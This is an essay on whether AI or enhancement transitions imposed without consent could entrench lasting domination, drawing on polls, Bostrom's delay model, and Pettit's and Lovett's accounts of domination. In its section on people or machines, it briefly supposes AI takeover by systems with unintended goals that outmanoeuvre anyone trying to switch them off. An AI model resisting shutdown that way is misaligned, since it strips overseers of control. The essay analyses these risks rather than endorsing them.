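# Whether technological transitions imposed without consent could lead to lasting domination

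## The worry and the argument in outline

The worry is that if a few people introduce a technology that remakes society without the consent of most others, they may gain power over everyone else that nobody can later take away. Writers on political philosophy, the long-term future and AI have each worked on parts of this argument.

Suppose a company builds AI systems that do nearly every kind of work better than people can, including research, policing and weapons design. Its directors and a handful of officials decide to use the systems without asking the other eight billion people, who have no vote or treaty through which they could refuse. At first, diseases disappear and goods get cheap. Twenty-five years later, the company's systems run the power grid, the ports and the army, and some people want different rulers. Striking has no effect because the economy no longer needs their labour,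 and the army cannot change sides because its soldiers are machines that obey the company. Nobody can remove the owners, even if they are pleasant and have never hurt anyone. Much the same would be true if a government controlled the systems instead.

### The technologies

A transformative technology is one that changes society about as much as farming or industry did. A technological transition is the period in which a society reorganises around such a technology. A transition is non-consensual if most of the people affected have neither agreed to it nor authorised it through a body answerable to them. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and industry took generations. The two technologies that matter most here might spread much faster.

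One such transition is radical enhancement, which might use gene editing, drugs or brain implants to give people abilities far beyond those of any human so far. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher Will MacAskill's summary of a longer paper, covers related possibilities in which medicine stops ageing, parents choose their children's preferences, or a religious zealot alters his own mind so that he can never doubt again. Some of these changes would make people more capable and others would only make them less likely to change, but both kinds matter to the argument. C. S. Lewis was already worried in the 1940s about the power that one generation might gain over its descendants.

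The other is an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast growth in machine intelligence, driven by AI that improves AI. Once AI can do part of the research into building better AI, each improvement helps it find the next one sooner. Whether this loop accelerates depends on the returns to research. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the software's performance, each round comes faster than the one before. If it yields less than that, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

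The paper's main forecast, a century's worth of technological progress within ten years, does not depend on that loop. The paper estimates that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, close to a doubling every year. On the trends of early 2025, the research effort AI could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run a given system was falling about tenfold a year while the computing power available was growing 2.5-fold. Human research effort was growing by about 4% a year. If AI's research effort came to match that of humans and its growth then slowed to fivefold a year, total effort would still increase ten-million-fold over the decade. Laboratory experiments and drug trials would not speed up nearly as much, so the paper raises its requirement from 600-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for them, which is still well below the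 projected increase.

Political decisions would not speed up to match, either. The paper illustrates the strain by imagining the twentieth century at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes the level of AI that worries him as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each able to work alone for days or weeks. In January he thought it might be one or two years away. By June he wrote that AI was producing most of the code at the major AI companies. In November, the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) described an outside review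 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the gain came from AI itself.

Doubling the pace of AI progress would require a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or roughly fourfold to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find, and Cotra estimates a speed-up of about tenfold, with a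 lot of uncertainty either way. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative.

Aligned AI is AI that reliably does what those in charge of it intend. This definition doesn't specify who is in charge or whether their intentions are good, so a dictator's drone army that never disobeys him counts as aligned.

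### The argument

The argument has five premises.

1. A transition to a transformative technology can happen without the consent of most of the people it affects.
2. Such a transition can give some agents power that the rest cannot check.
3. Those agents would have the motive and the means to keep that power.
4. The forces that ended earlier regimes would be weaker against them.
5. The rest could not leave.

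The conclusion is that domination could last for a very long time. In roughly the philosopher Philip Pettit's sense of the word, people are dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices and they cannot check that power, even if it is never used. The pleasant owners in the opening case therefore count as dominating everyone else.

Premise 1 can hold even when a company builds in the open, since most people may still say they would rather it didn't. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll in which eight in ten also wanted AI kept under human control. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports another survey, which presented slightly more than 2,000 Americans with the hopeful futures that AI companies describe. In that survey, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 58% would push a button to stop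 AI from advancing. Development has sped up anyway. However, these polls covered only one country, and answering a pollster is far from formally refusing consent.

The second premise rests on the fact that rulers have long needed other people. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and clerks who might desert him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* identifies automated armies and bureaucracies as a danger because they could carry out a ruler's orders with nobody in a position to refuse. A small group could then make decisions for a large population without its cooperation.

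Such a group would not necessarily stay in power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI could lead to catastrophe, points out that concentration of power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Elections, revolts, rival states and old age have all removed entrenched rulers, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Premises 3 to 5 are meant to explain this.

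A ruler who sincerely believes that any successor would do worse has reason enough to keep power, so the motive in premise 3 need not be greed. An early lead can also provide the means to extend it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes early leaders who buy up scarce minerals and the best sites for power stations before others see their value, file huge numbers of patents, and use their influence while they have it to shape the rules that latecomers will face.

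Premise 4 concerns how long domination could last. Rulers die, their children want other things, and new inventions, such as a weapon or the printing press, upset the old order. Forethought's summary describes how each of these limits could disappear. Digital minds would not age, designed offspring could inherit their makers' values intact, and a civilisation that had already invented every major technology would have no disruptive inventions left to come. These are all routes to lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before.

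People have escaped bad regimes by crossing a border, and countries have escaped dependence by building for themselves what a stronger neighbour had. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the perpetual technological cage*, predicts that the first countries to build superintelligence would prevent the second kind of escape by stopping all others from building it, by force if necessary. The post compares this to the treaties that the early nuclear powers set up against the spread of the bomb, but argues that a monopoly on superintelligence would be worse because it would restrict "the means of invention itself".

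All of this supports only a conclusion about what *could* happen, and even that requires the five premises to be possible together, in one course of events, not just separately. Suppose unchecked power of the kind in premise 2 only ever arose from a close race between several states. Each state might then dominate its own people, but those people would have somewhere else to go, so premise 5 would fail.

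The claim that domination *would* last requires probabilities. If each premise were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about a third. This figure covers only one route to lasting domination, and others may exist. Few people who take the argument seriously claim certainty. MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three. He says he is not very confident that the mechanisms for making power permanent will appear, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth working on now.

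### Two claims about consent

Consent appears only in premise 1. Premises 2 to 5 would apply equally to a technology that everyone had voted for. A population could agree to automate its army, with full information and by a large majority, and find thirty years later that it could not reverse the decision. There are two answers to the question of what the lack of consent adds to the argument.

The moral claim is that imposing such a change on people is itself a wrong, which a good outcome does not cancel. Teslo makes a version of this claim when she calls it unfair to foist something so momentous on the rest of humanity while giving them no say in its shape. Some developers partly agree. Teslo recounts an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who expects AI to leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable and says, "People should be angry at me and everyone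 else developing AI."

Even caution can be an imposition in this sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models, so that work on the risks could keep up. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking who should set the pace and whether the industry should police itself at all. His objection would apply even if Amodei's proposed pace were exactly right.

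The causal claim is that an imposed transition is more likely to lead to lasting domination than an agreed transition to the same technology. One reason to believe it is that people whose agreement is needed can set conditions, such as limits on who may command the machines, while they still have something to bargain with. Another is that a group able to push through a change of this size without other people's agreement has already shown that it can do without them.

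The moral claim that imposing a technology without consent is wrong and the causal claim that it could lead to lasting domination could each be true without the other. Imposition might be wrong even if it had no effect on who ends up in power. Someone who sees nothing wrong in imposing a beneficial technology could still fear that a habit of imposing would lead to domination. Evidence about how regimes last bears on the causal claim but not the moral one.

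### People or machines

"Agents" in the second premise covers both people who rule by controlling machines, as in the opening case, and machines that rule because they have goals their makers did not intend and can outmanoeuvre anyone who tries to switch them off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats these as separate dangers, human takeover and AI takeover. The public seems to separate them too. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

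The premises apply differently to human rulers and machines. It is easy to understand why a human ruler would want to stay in power. For a machine, the motive in premise 3 depends on the goals it acquired in training, which researchers cannot yet reliably identify or control. But a human ruler will die of old age unless medicine intervenes, while someone can copy a machine onto new hardware for as long as hardware exists.

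Perfectly aligned AI would rule out government by machines with aims of their own, but it would give a human ruler the obedient army and civil service that the second premise describes. Domination could also come more slowly, without anyone seizing power. Teslo borrows the term "gradual disempowerment" for this path, in which machines take over one job after another and people lose the leverage that their work and their place in institutions now give them. Eventually the owners may still hold legal title while the machines make every decision, and people would have trouble telling whether the owners or the machines ruled them.

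## What it means for a transition to lack consent

Premise 1 concerns transitions that most people have not agreed to, and people mean very different things by agreement. Nearly every technology counts as imposed on somebody if everyone it affects must agree to it, but almost none does if continuing to live with it is enough.

### Five meanings of consent

Individual informed consent comes from medicine. A patient gives it when she understands the operation and its risks, could refuse without punishment, and says yes. Her family can't say yes for her while she is awake and competent, and neither can a majority of the other patients on the ward.

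Tacit consent is agreement that people give through their actions. John Locke relied on it in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), because hardly anyone has ever expressly agreed to be governed by the state they live under. He wrote that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory agrees to obey its laws, whether he owns an estate there, rents a room for a week or is only "travelling freely on the highway". Locke thought that someone who had consented only in this way could end the obligation by giving up his property and leaving.

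In his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume rejected the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume wrote that claiming he consents by staying is like claiming that a man on a ship freely accepts the captain's rule, "though he was carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he jumped off. Staying expresses agreement only if the person could have left and knew that the choice was his.

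Hume still thought the peasant should obey the law, because society would fall apart if people did not obey their governments. He thought consent had little to do with it. Someone could defend a technological transition in the same way, by arguing that it does people good whether or not they agreed to it. That defence is coherent, but anyone who makes it concedes premise 1.

People who agree to use an AI product consent only to that product. The claim that they have consented to AI more broadly resembles Locke's argument that anyone who travels a country's highways consents to its government. A woman who asks a chatbot to tidy up a cover letter has not approved its maker's plan to build something that outthinks everyone alive. Many users are also under pressure. In Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes students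 who use AI because their classmates do, and artists and programmers who would lose work to cheaper rivals if they didn't. Parents and employees might one day face the same pressure over enhancement. Even consent to the product is limited, because the company can change the terms. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) points out that the firm that trains the model also owns the infrastructure and revises the rules of use on its own. The transition also affects people who have never used a chatbot.

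Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were informed and thinking clearly. A surgeon rightly relies on it when she operates on an unconscious crash victim, because she can't ask and nearly everyone wants to survive a crash. It's much less convincing when the people concerned can be asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Whoever imagines the informed public also tends to imagine people who agree with him, so an AI researcher who expects cures for every disease will picture voters who expect them too.

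Under majority authorisation, a body answerable to the people affected votes to approve the change. Locke thought that founding a political community required everyone's agreement, but that the majority had to decide after that. He considered unanimity, the fifth standard, "next to impossible ever to be had", because some people are always ill or busy and the rest disagree with one another.

Premise 1 is about most of the people affected, so a single refusal makes no difference. It therefore avoids a common objection to consent arguments, that a universal veto would stop everything. Critics are right that requiring unanimity would have this effect. It would even protect existing harms, because whoever profits from a harm could veto the remedy.

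### Four technologies

The standards lead to different conclusions about vaccination, electrification, gene drives and superintelligence. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use one against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task.

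| Standard | Vaccination | Electrification | Gene drive | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual informed consent | Forbids only compulsory programmes | Allows household connections, forbids lines and smoke that neighbours refuse | Forbids | Forbids |
| Tacit consent | Allows if refusing is easy | Allows while refusing is cheap | Forbids, as nobody can step aside | Forbids, as nobody can step aside |
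| Hypothetical consent | Allows | Allows | Probably allows | Depends on whose forecast is right |
| Majority authorisation | Allows, even if compulsory | Allows | Allows if the countries in the insect's range agree | Forbids until a vote |
| Unanimity | Forbids if one person objects to the programme | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

Vaccination is an easy case for individual consent because a doctor can vaccinate one person and not the next. England made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853, then in 1898 let parents with a conscientious objection opt out. Parliament authorised both policies, but only the second respected individual consent, or at least the parents' consent.

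A release of gene-drive mosquitoes can't be limited to the villagers who want it. If one resident refuses, either she gets the mosquitoes anyway or her neighbours go without. Requiring individual consent for a technology like this therefore means requiring unanimity. That is a serious drawback when malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them small children. A national parliament could approve a release, but mosquitoes cross borders, so the right electorate is everyone in the insect's range.

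Nobody held a referendum on electricity, but people authorised it in pieces, over decades. City councils decided which companies could string wires, legislatures regulated prices, and under the Rural Electrification Act of 1936 the US government lent money to cooperatives that farmers chose to join. Each town could look at how things had gone in the last one, and households could refuse, as some Amish communities still do. A transition that took ten years would leave much less room for this kind of gradual approval. Electricity is therefore weak support for the objection that it would be odd to start voting on technologies now because nobody voted on earlier ones. In much of early industry, inventors did ask nobody, but their example shows that people can get away with imposing a technology, not that they were entitled to.

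Unanimity is too strict, since it would have blocked the power grid, while hypothetical consent is too easy for an enthusiast to satisfy. Majority authorisation would have allowed the grid and still rules out some transitions. Its weak point is the electorate, because superintelligence would affect everyone and no body is accountable to everyone. A treaty ratified by national legislatures would come closest, although it would leave out people whose legislatures aren't accountable to them.

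### Acting without permission

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a September 2026 essay by the philosopher Émile Torres, accuses AI companies of releasing AI on the world without people's consent while predicting that it would take everyone's job and perhaps destroy the world. Torres recalls that in 2016 Sam Altman of OpenAI talked of letting "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, which OpenAI never did. Altman's reason was that in other people's place, he would want to know why OpenAI got to decide his future.

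Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, make a calmer version of the case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches or beats the median human at any mental task. They argue that public debate has focused on guardrails, or rules for building AGI safely, when it should first settle whether to give AGI a democratic "greenlight" at all. They also criticize companies' public consultations, because the companies choose which subjects are open for comment. With tens of billions of dollars invested, they say, financial interests will eventually determine the agenda. They cite human cloning, which societies chose to hold back, against the claim that technology can't be stopped.

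A company could answer that it already has permission, because it obeys the law and an elected legislature could stop it at any time but hasn't. This argument is better than the one about users, since legislators know that the matter is up to them, which is the condition Hume set. It has some force for Americans, though a legislature's inaction is weak evidence of consent if it has never voted on the question. It has no force for the roughly 96% of humanity who live outside the United States, because the US Congress doesn't answer to them.

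It is also unclear what people would be approving. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collects definitions of AGI and finds that they disagree about what matters. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. A test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar American home and make coffee. A voter who approves one of these has not approved the other. The paper argues that if only large corporations promote a vision of AGI, power rather than legitimacy decides whose values win.

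### What the public has agreed to

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon among the signatories. The statement's site has shown 71,390 signatures, and the institute's list of open letters has shown 134,015. Neither number measures public opinion, because the signers are self-selected.

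The institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults at the same time. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Aguirre, who runs the institute: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He added that the institute had asked, and that people found it unacceptable, though the poll covered only Americans.

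Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) contains the full results of an online survey conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm first gave respondents a description of superhuman AI, including the claim that it could follow within months or weeks of AI as good as human experts. Asked how it should be developed, 64% chose one of two cautious answers, with 30% saying never and about a third allowing it once someone had confirmed that it was controllable and safe. Another 16% were content with ordinary business development or wanted it as fast as possible. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the results showed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He counted everyone except the 5% who, according to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025),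 chose "as quickly as possible", so his figure includes the undecided and people who would leave development to the market.

People's answers depend heavily on the alternatives they are given. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey that asked 1,007 likely US voters, recruited from online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, to choose between pairs of policies. A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. When the pollsters instead asked people to agree or disagree that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they control it, 82% agreed. Questions of that sort tend to produce high numbers, because agreeing is easy and no downside has been mentioned.

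In a survey Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

Questions about pace get a similar answer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That same month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported majority support for a bill that would come close to stopping it by imposing a pause and banning superintelligence.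 The two September results are hard to reconcile unless many people favour whichever restriction the pollster describes.

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept very powerful AI, but only on conditions that nobody has yet met. They don't support Torres's claim that the public would probably vote to end the whole enterprise. Still, building such AI before those conditions are met would lack consent, just as it would to operate on a patient who won't sign until she has seen the surgeon's record.

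The polls also hint at whom people would authorise. Bryson Gillette's respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. National regulators and independent scientific organisations came next, and the companies building it came fourth. Fortune reports that Americans have little confidence in either political party to manage AI. These preferences complicate majority authorisation, because voters can remove politicians but not an international scientific body.

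### Imposing a risk

Suppose a developer believes that its next system has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and launches it anyway. The launch imposes 80 million expected deaths, about the population of Germany, on people who did not agree to the risk. That figure is an average over a 99% chance that the system kills nobody and a 1% chance that it kills everyone.

The developer may wrong people even if the gamble succeeds. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The gun doesn't fire, and the man never finds out. Most people think the shooter still wronged him, because the shooter had no right to take that chance with another person's life.

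Not every risk needs the consent of everyone exposed to it. Drivers put pedestrians at risk every day, and no one thinks they need each pedestrian's permission. Driving is acceptable because the risk per trip is tiny, pedestrians or their families get similar benefits from roads, elected legislatures set the speed limits, and insurers compensate the injured. The developer's launch has none of these features. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as about the most that an industry may impose on members of the public, and the launch's 1% risk is a hundred times that. A farmer in Bolivia puts the developer at no comparable risk. No legislature that answers to him has approved the launch, and after the bad outcome nobody would be left to claim compensation.

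Torres asks what would happen if the head of a fertiliser company in Toronto announced a new compound that he thought might blow up and kill everyone in North America. The police would presumably visit him. Yet according to Torres, Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 25%, and Elon Musk puts it at 20%. A 25% chance means 2 billion expected deaths. Nobody can derive such numbers from data, and the true risk may be far smaller, but people who believe the risk is that high owe everyone else an explanation for going ahead.

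### The cost of waiting

The calculation so far leaves out the launch's possible benefits. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that did what its makers intended might cure most of what kills them. On that assumption, a year's delay would result in about 62 million deaths. A 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as 15 months of delay. If Bostrom is right, people who block superintelligence are also risking the lives of others without their consent.

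The philosopher Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who will die within months without a risky operation, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence works, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they can expect to live 1,400 years. Launching it then raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone at once is below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

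Few people would launch at 90% if they could make the system safer by waiting, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait. He assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p₀ is the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, m₀ today's death rate (1 in 40 a year) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

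Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The formula then gives a launch date of today if the current risk is 1%, about eight months from now if it is 20%, and a little over nine years from now if it is 50%. In the last two cases, launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because from then on another year of deaths does more harm than another year of research prevents. A 19% risk to 8 billion people is about 1.5 billion expected deaths.

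Some of Bostrom's later models give less weight to the distant future or assume people dislike gambling with their lives. Others assume safety research speeds up once the system exists and researchers can test it. In many of these models, the best course is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full use. He considers only people alive today and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

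Comparing the AI transition to surgery leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses for herself, and a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would triple her life expectancy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up AI, as things stand, abhorrent. He doesn't want the operation, even though he is 58 and it should look better for him than for the average person on Bostrom's figures.

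Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so by his reasoning they should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41% of those under 35. Bostrom notes that people may be misinformed about their interests, expect different things from AI, or care more about their grandchildren than themselves. That could explain the gap, but anyone who cites the interests of the old as a reason to hurry should also mention that the old are the most worried.

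The objection does refute the common assumption that waiting is the safe choice and needs no justification. Someone dying of cancer has a real complaint against people who delay a cure. If the cure affected only her, nobody else's consent would matter and she should be free to try it. But this treatment might also kill her neighbours, and her consent doesn't cover them.

### Changes that nobody can undo

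Majority rule is fair to the losers partly because they might win next time. A government that 49% of voters opposed has to face them again in a few years, and a new majority can repeal what the old one did. An irreversible decision removes this reason for accepting defeat, because this year's majority decides for every later one. That is a good argument for requiring a stronger mandate for irreversible changes than for reversible ones. Constitutions already work somewhat like this. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and even then Americans can repeal the amendment later, as they did with Prohibition.

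By this reasoning, a vaccination programme needs only an ordinary majority, since a government can end it next year. A gene drive needs a larger majority, and a superintelligence that nobody could switch off would need the largest.

It is harder to say which changes are irreversible. Engineers could take down the power grid, but a country that tried it now would go hungry within weeks. A change is reversible in practice only if people can back out without unbearable hardship. With electricity, people gradually lost that option without anyone deciding they should. If AI went the same way, a vote held after hospitals and food suppliers had come to depend on it would be about as free as the choice of Hume's passenger, who can leave the ship only by jumping into the ocean.

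Some people will die because of a delay, and Bostrom could say that this makes waiting as irreversible as launching. That is true for those who die, but a society that waits a year can still launch the year after, while it may have no way to undo a launch. This reply would be weaker if a short moratorium turned into a permanent ban, as Bostrom warns it might. Fixed dates for voting again would help. A two-thirds requirement also has a drawback, since it lets slightly more than a third of voters block everyone else, including the dying. This is a milder form of the problem Locke saw in requiring unanimity.

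People who don't exist yet would live with the result for longest. They can't consent to superintelligence, to its absence, or to anything else, so a rule that required their agreement would forbid every course of action. But the living can leave them able to choose. Hume observed that human generations, unlike those of silkworms or butterflies, don't replace each other all at once. New people keep arriving in a society whose rules others have already made. That is tolerable when the newcomers can help to change the rules, but even a very large majority today could vote that chance away.

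Few people who ask for a stronger mandate say how strong it should be. The October 2025 statement requires "strong public buy-in" but doesn't specify a percentage, which public has to agree, or who would measure the agreement.

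## Domination: power that those subject to it cannot check

A large majority could vote itself a master, so consent alone does not rule out domination. The exact definition comes from Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*, where he held that one agent dominates another to the extent that

1. it is able to interfere,
2. it can do so on an arbitrary basis, and
3. the interference would affect choices that are open to the other.

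*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines interference as taking away one of a person's options, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of someone who wants to stop a neighbour cycling. They can crush her bike, slash a tyre so that she has to repair it first, or convince her that only idiots cycle.

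Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking one's mind, moving house or entering contracts. These are choices that everyone in a society can make at the same time without getting in each other's way.

### The kind master

Pettit (2024) argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that freedom requires more than non-interference. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who defended the common view that non-interference is enough, compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit objects that there may be a doorkeeper. If the doorkeeper can shut any door whenever he likes, people get through only because he lets them.

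The standard example is a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. If freedom is non-interference, this slave is largely free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that, on this view, a slave who got better at reading his master's moods and staying on his good side would also become freer. Most people would say he was only getting better at coping with slavery. Joseph Priestley made a similar point in 1769 about Britain's lightly governed American colonies. If the English could make the colonists pay one penny, he wrote, "they may compel them to pay the last penny they have".

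Some philosophers reply that a kind master is a problem only because he might turn cruel. On their view, domination is just a risk of interference, and people should worry about it in proportion to the risk. Pettit answers that the master's power is a separate problem, which stays the same however unlikely he is to use that power. If a superintelligence is almost certain to behave well, nearly all of the problem disappears on the first view, but much of it remains on Pettit's.

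### What counts as a check

Pettit calls power arbitrary if the people subject to it have no control over its use. A master's power over a slave is arbitrary in this sense even if the slave can predict exactly what the master will do and the master does nothing but good. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her a drink that evening, he interferes with her choice but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the key back the next day. Similarly, Pettit thinks a state can tax and police its citizens without dominating them if they have an equal share in controlling it.

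The political theorist Frank Lovett argues in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* that power stops being arbitrary when effective rules that everybody knows reliably constrain it, even if the people subject to it had no part in writing them. He imagines a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules favour the rulers, but Lovett counts the change as a reduction in domination because the rulers can no longer do whatever they like. In earlier work he accepted that racial segregation might stop being domination, while remaining oppressive, if officials kept strictly to explicit rules.

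Suppose an AI company publishes the rules for its systems and gives the public no say in them. If the company can rewrite the rules whenever it likes, neither Lovett nor Pettit would count them as a check. If an independent court enforces the rules and the company can't change them, Lovett would say that the company dominates people less, while Pettit would still ask what the public could do about a bad rule. Pettit's standard fits the argument about technological transitions better, because people could spend centuries under predictable rules they couldn't change.

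No law can make interference impossible, so Pettit needs to say how much protection is enough. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on whether fear is justified, so a timid woman with secure legal rights passes even if she trembles in front of her boss, while a defiant slave fails even if he fears nobody. The test doesn't require equal wealth. A rich man may ride in a chauffeur-driven car while others take the bus, provided his money doesn't let him push them around.

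The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that domination, on this definition, is everywhere, because any group of people might gang up on someone. Pettit replies that a power somebody has is different from a power somebody might acquire. Customers in a café don't dominate a newcomer merely because they could combine to throw him out, but they do if they are hostile racists and they all know they would back one another up. By this standard, a company that may one day build superintelligence does not yet dominate a farmer in Bolivia, although it may already be putting him at risk. Premise 2 of the argument concerns the power that the company would have after the transition.

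### How domination varies in degree

Lovett defines domination as dependence on a social relationship in which another person or group wields arbitrary power. In his original account, domination grows with how dependent the weaker side is, how unequal the two sides' power is, and how arbitrary the stronger side's power is. He measures dependence by exit cost, or what a person would lose by leaving the relationship.

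Two cleaners work for an employer who can sack either of them on a whim. If sacked, one could start an equally good job within days, while the other would lose her right to stay in the country. The employer has the same legal power over both, but the second cleaner has to put up with far more. A contract that allowed dismissal only for stated reasons would make the employer's power less arbitrary, and a strong union would make it less one-sided. Either would help the second cleaner, even if leaving the job would still end her right to stay.

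Lovett later dropped the requirement of unequal power in response to the philosopher Andreas Schmidt, who described two equally skilled gunslingers in a place without law. Either could kill the other at any moment, so each is at the other's mercy although neither is stronger. Two rival states with equally powerful AI might be in the same position. The owners in the opening case dominate people under both versions of the theory, because nobody can leave, match their power or hold them to any rule.

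### A friendly superintelligence

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined what would happen once computers had taken control. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers have since worked on how to make a superintelligence friendly, so that it would look after human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, which amount to this:

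1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The steps about freedom and domination come from Pettit. Sparrow's own work is mostly on step 4. He answers the objection that a friendly machine would interfere only for people's good by arguing that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator.

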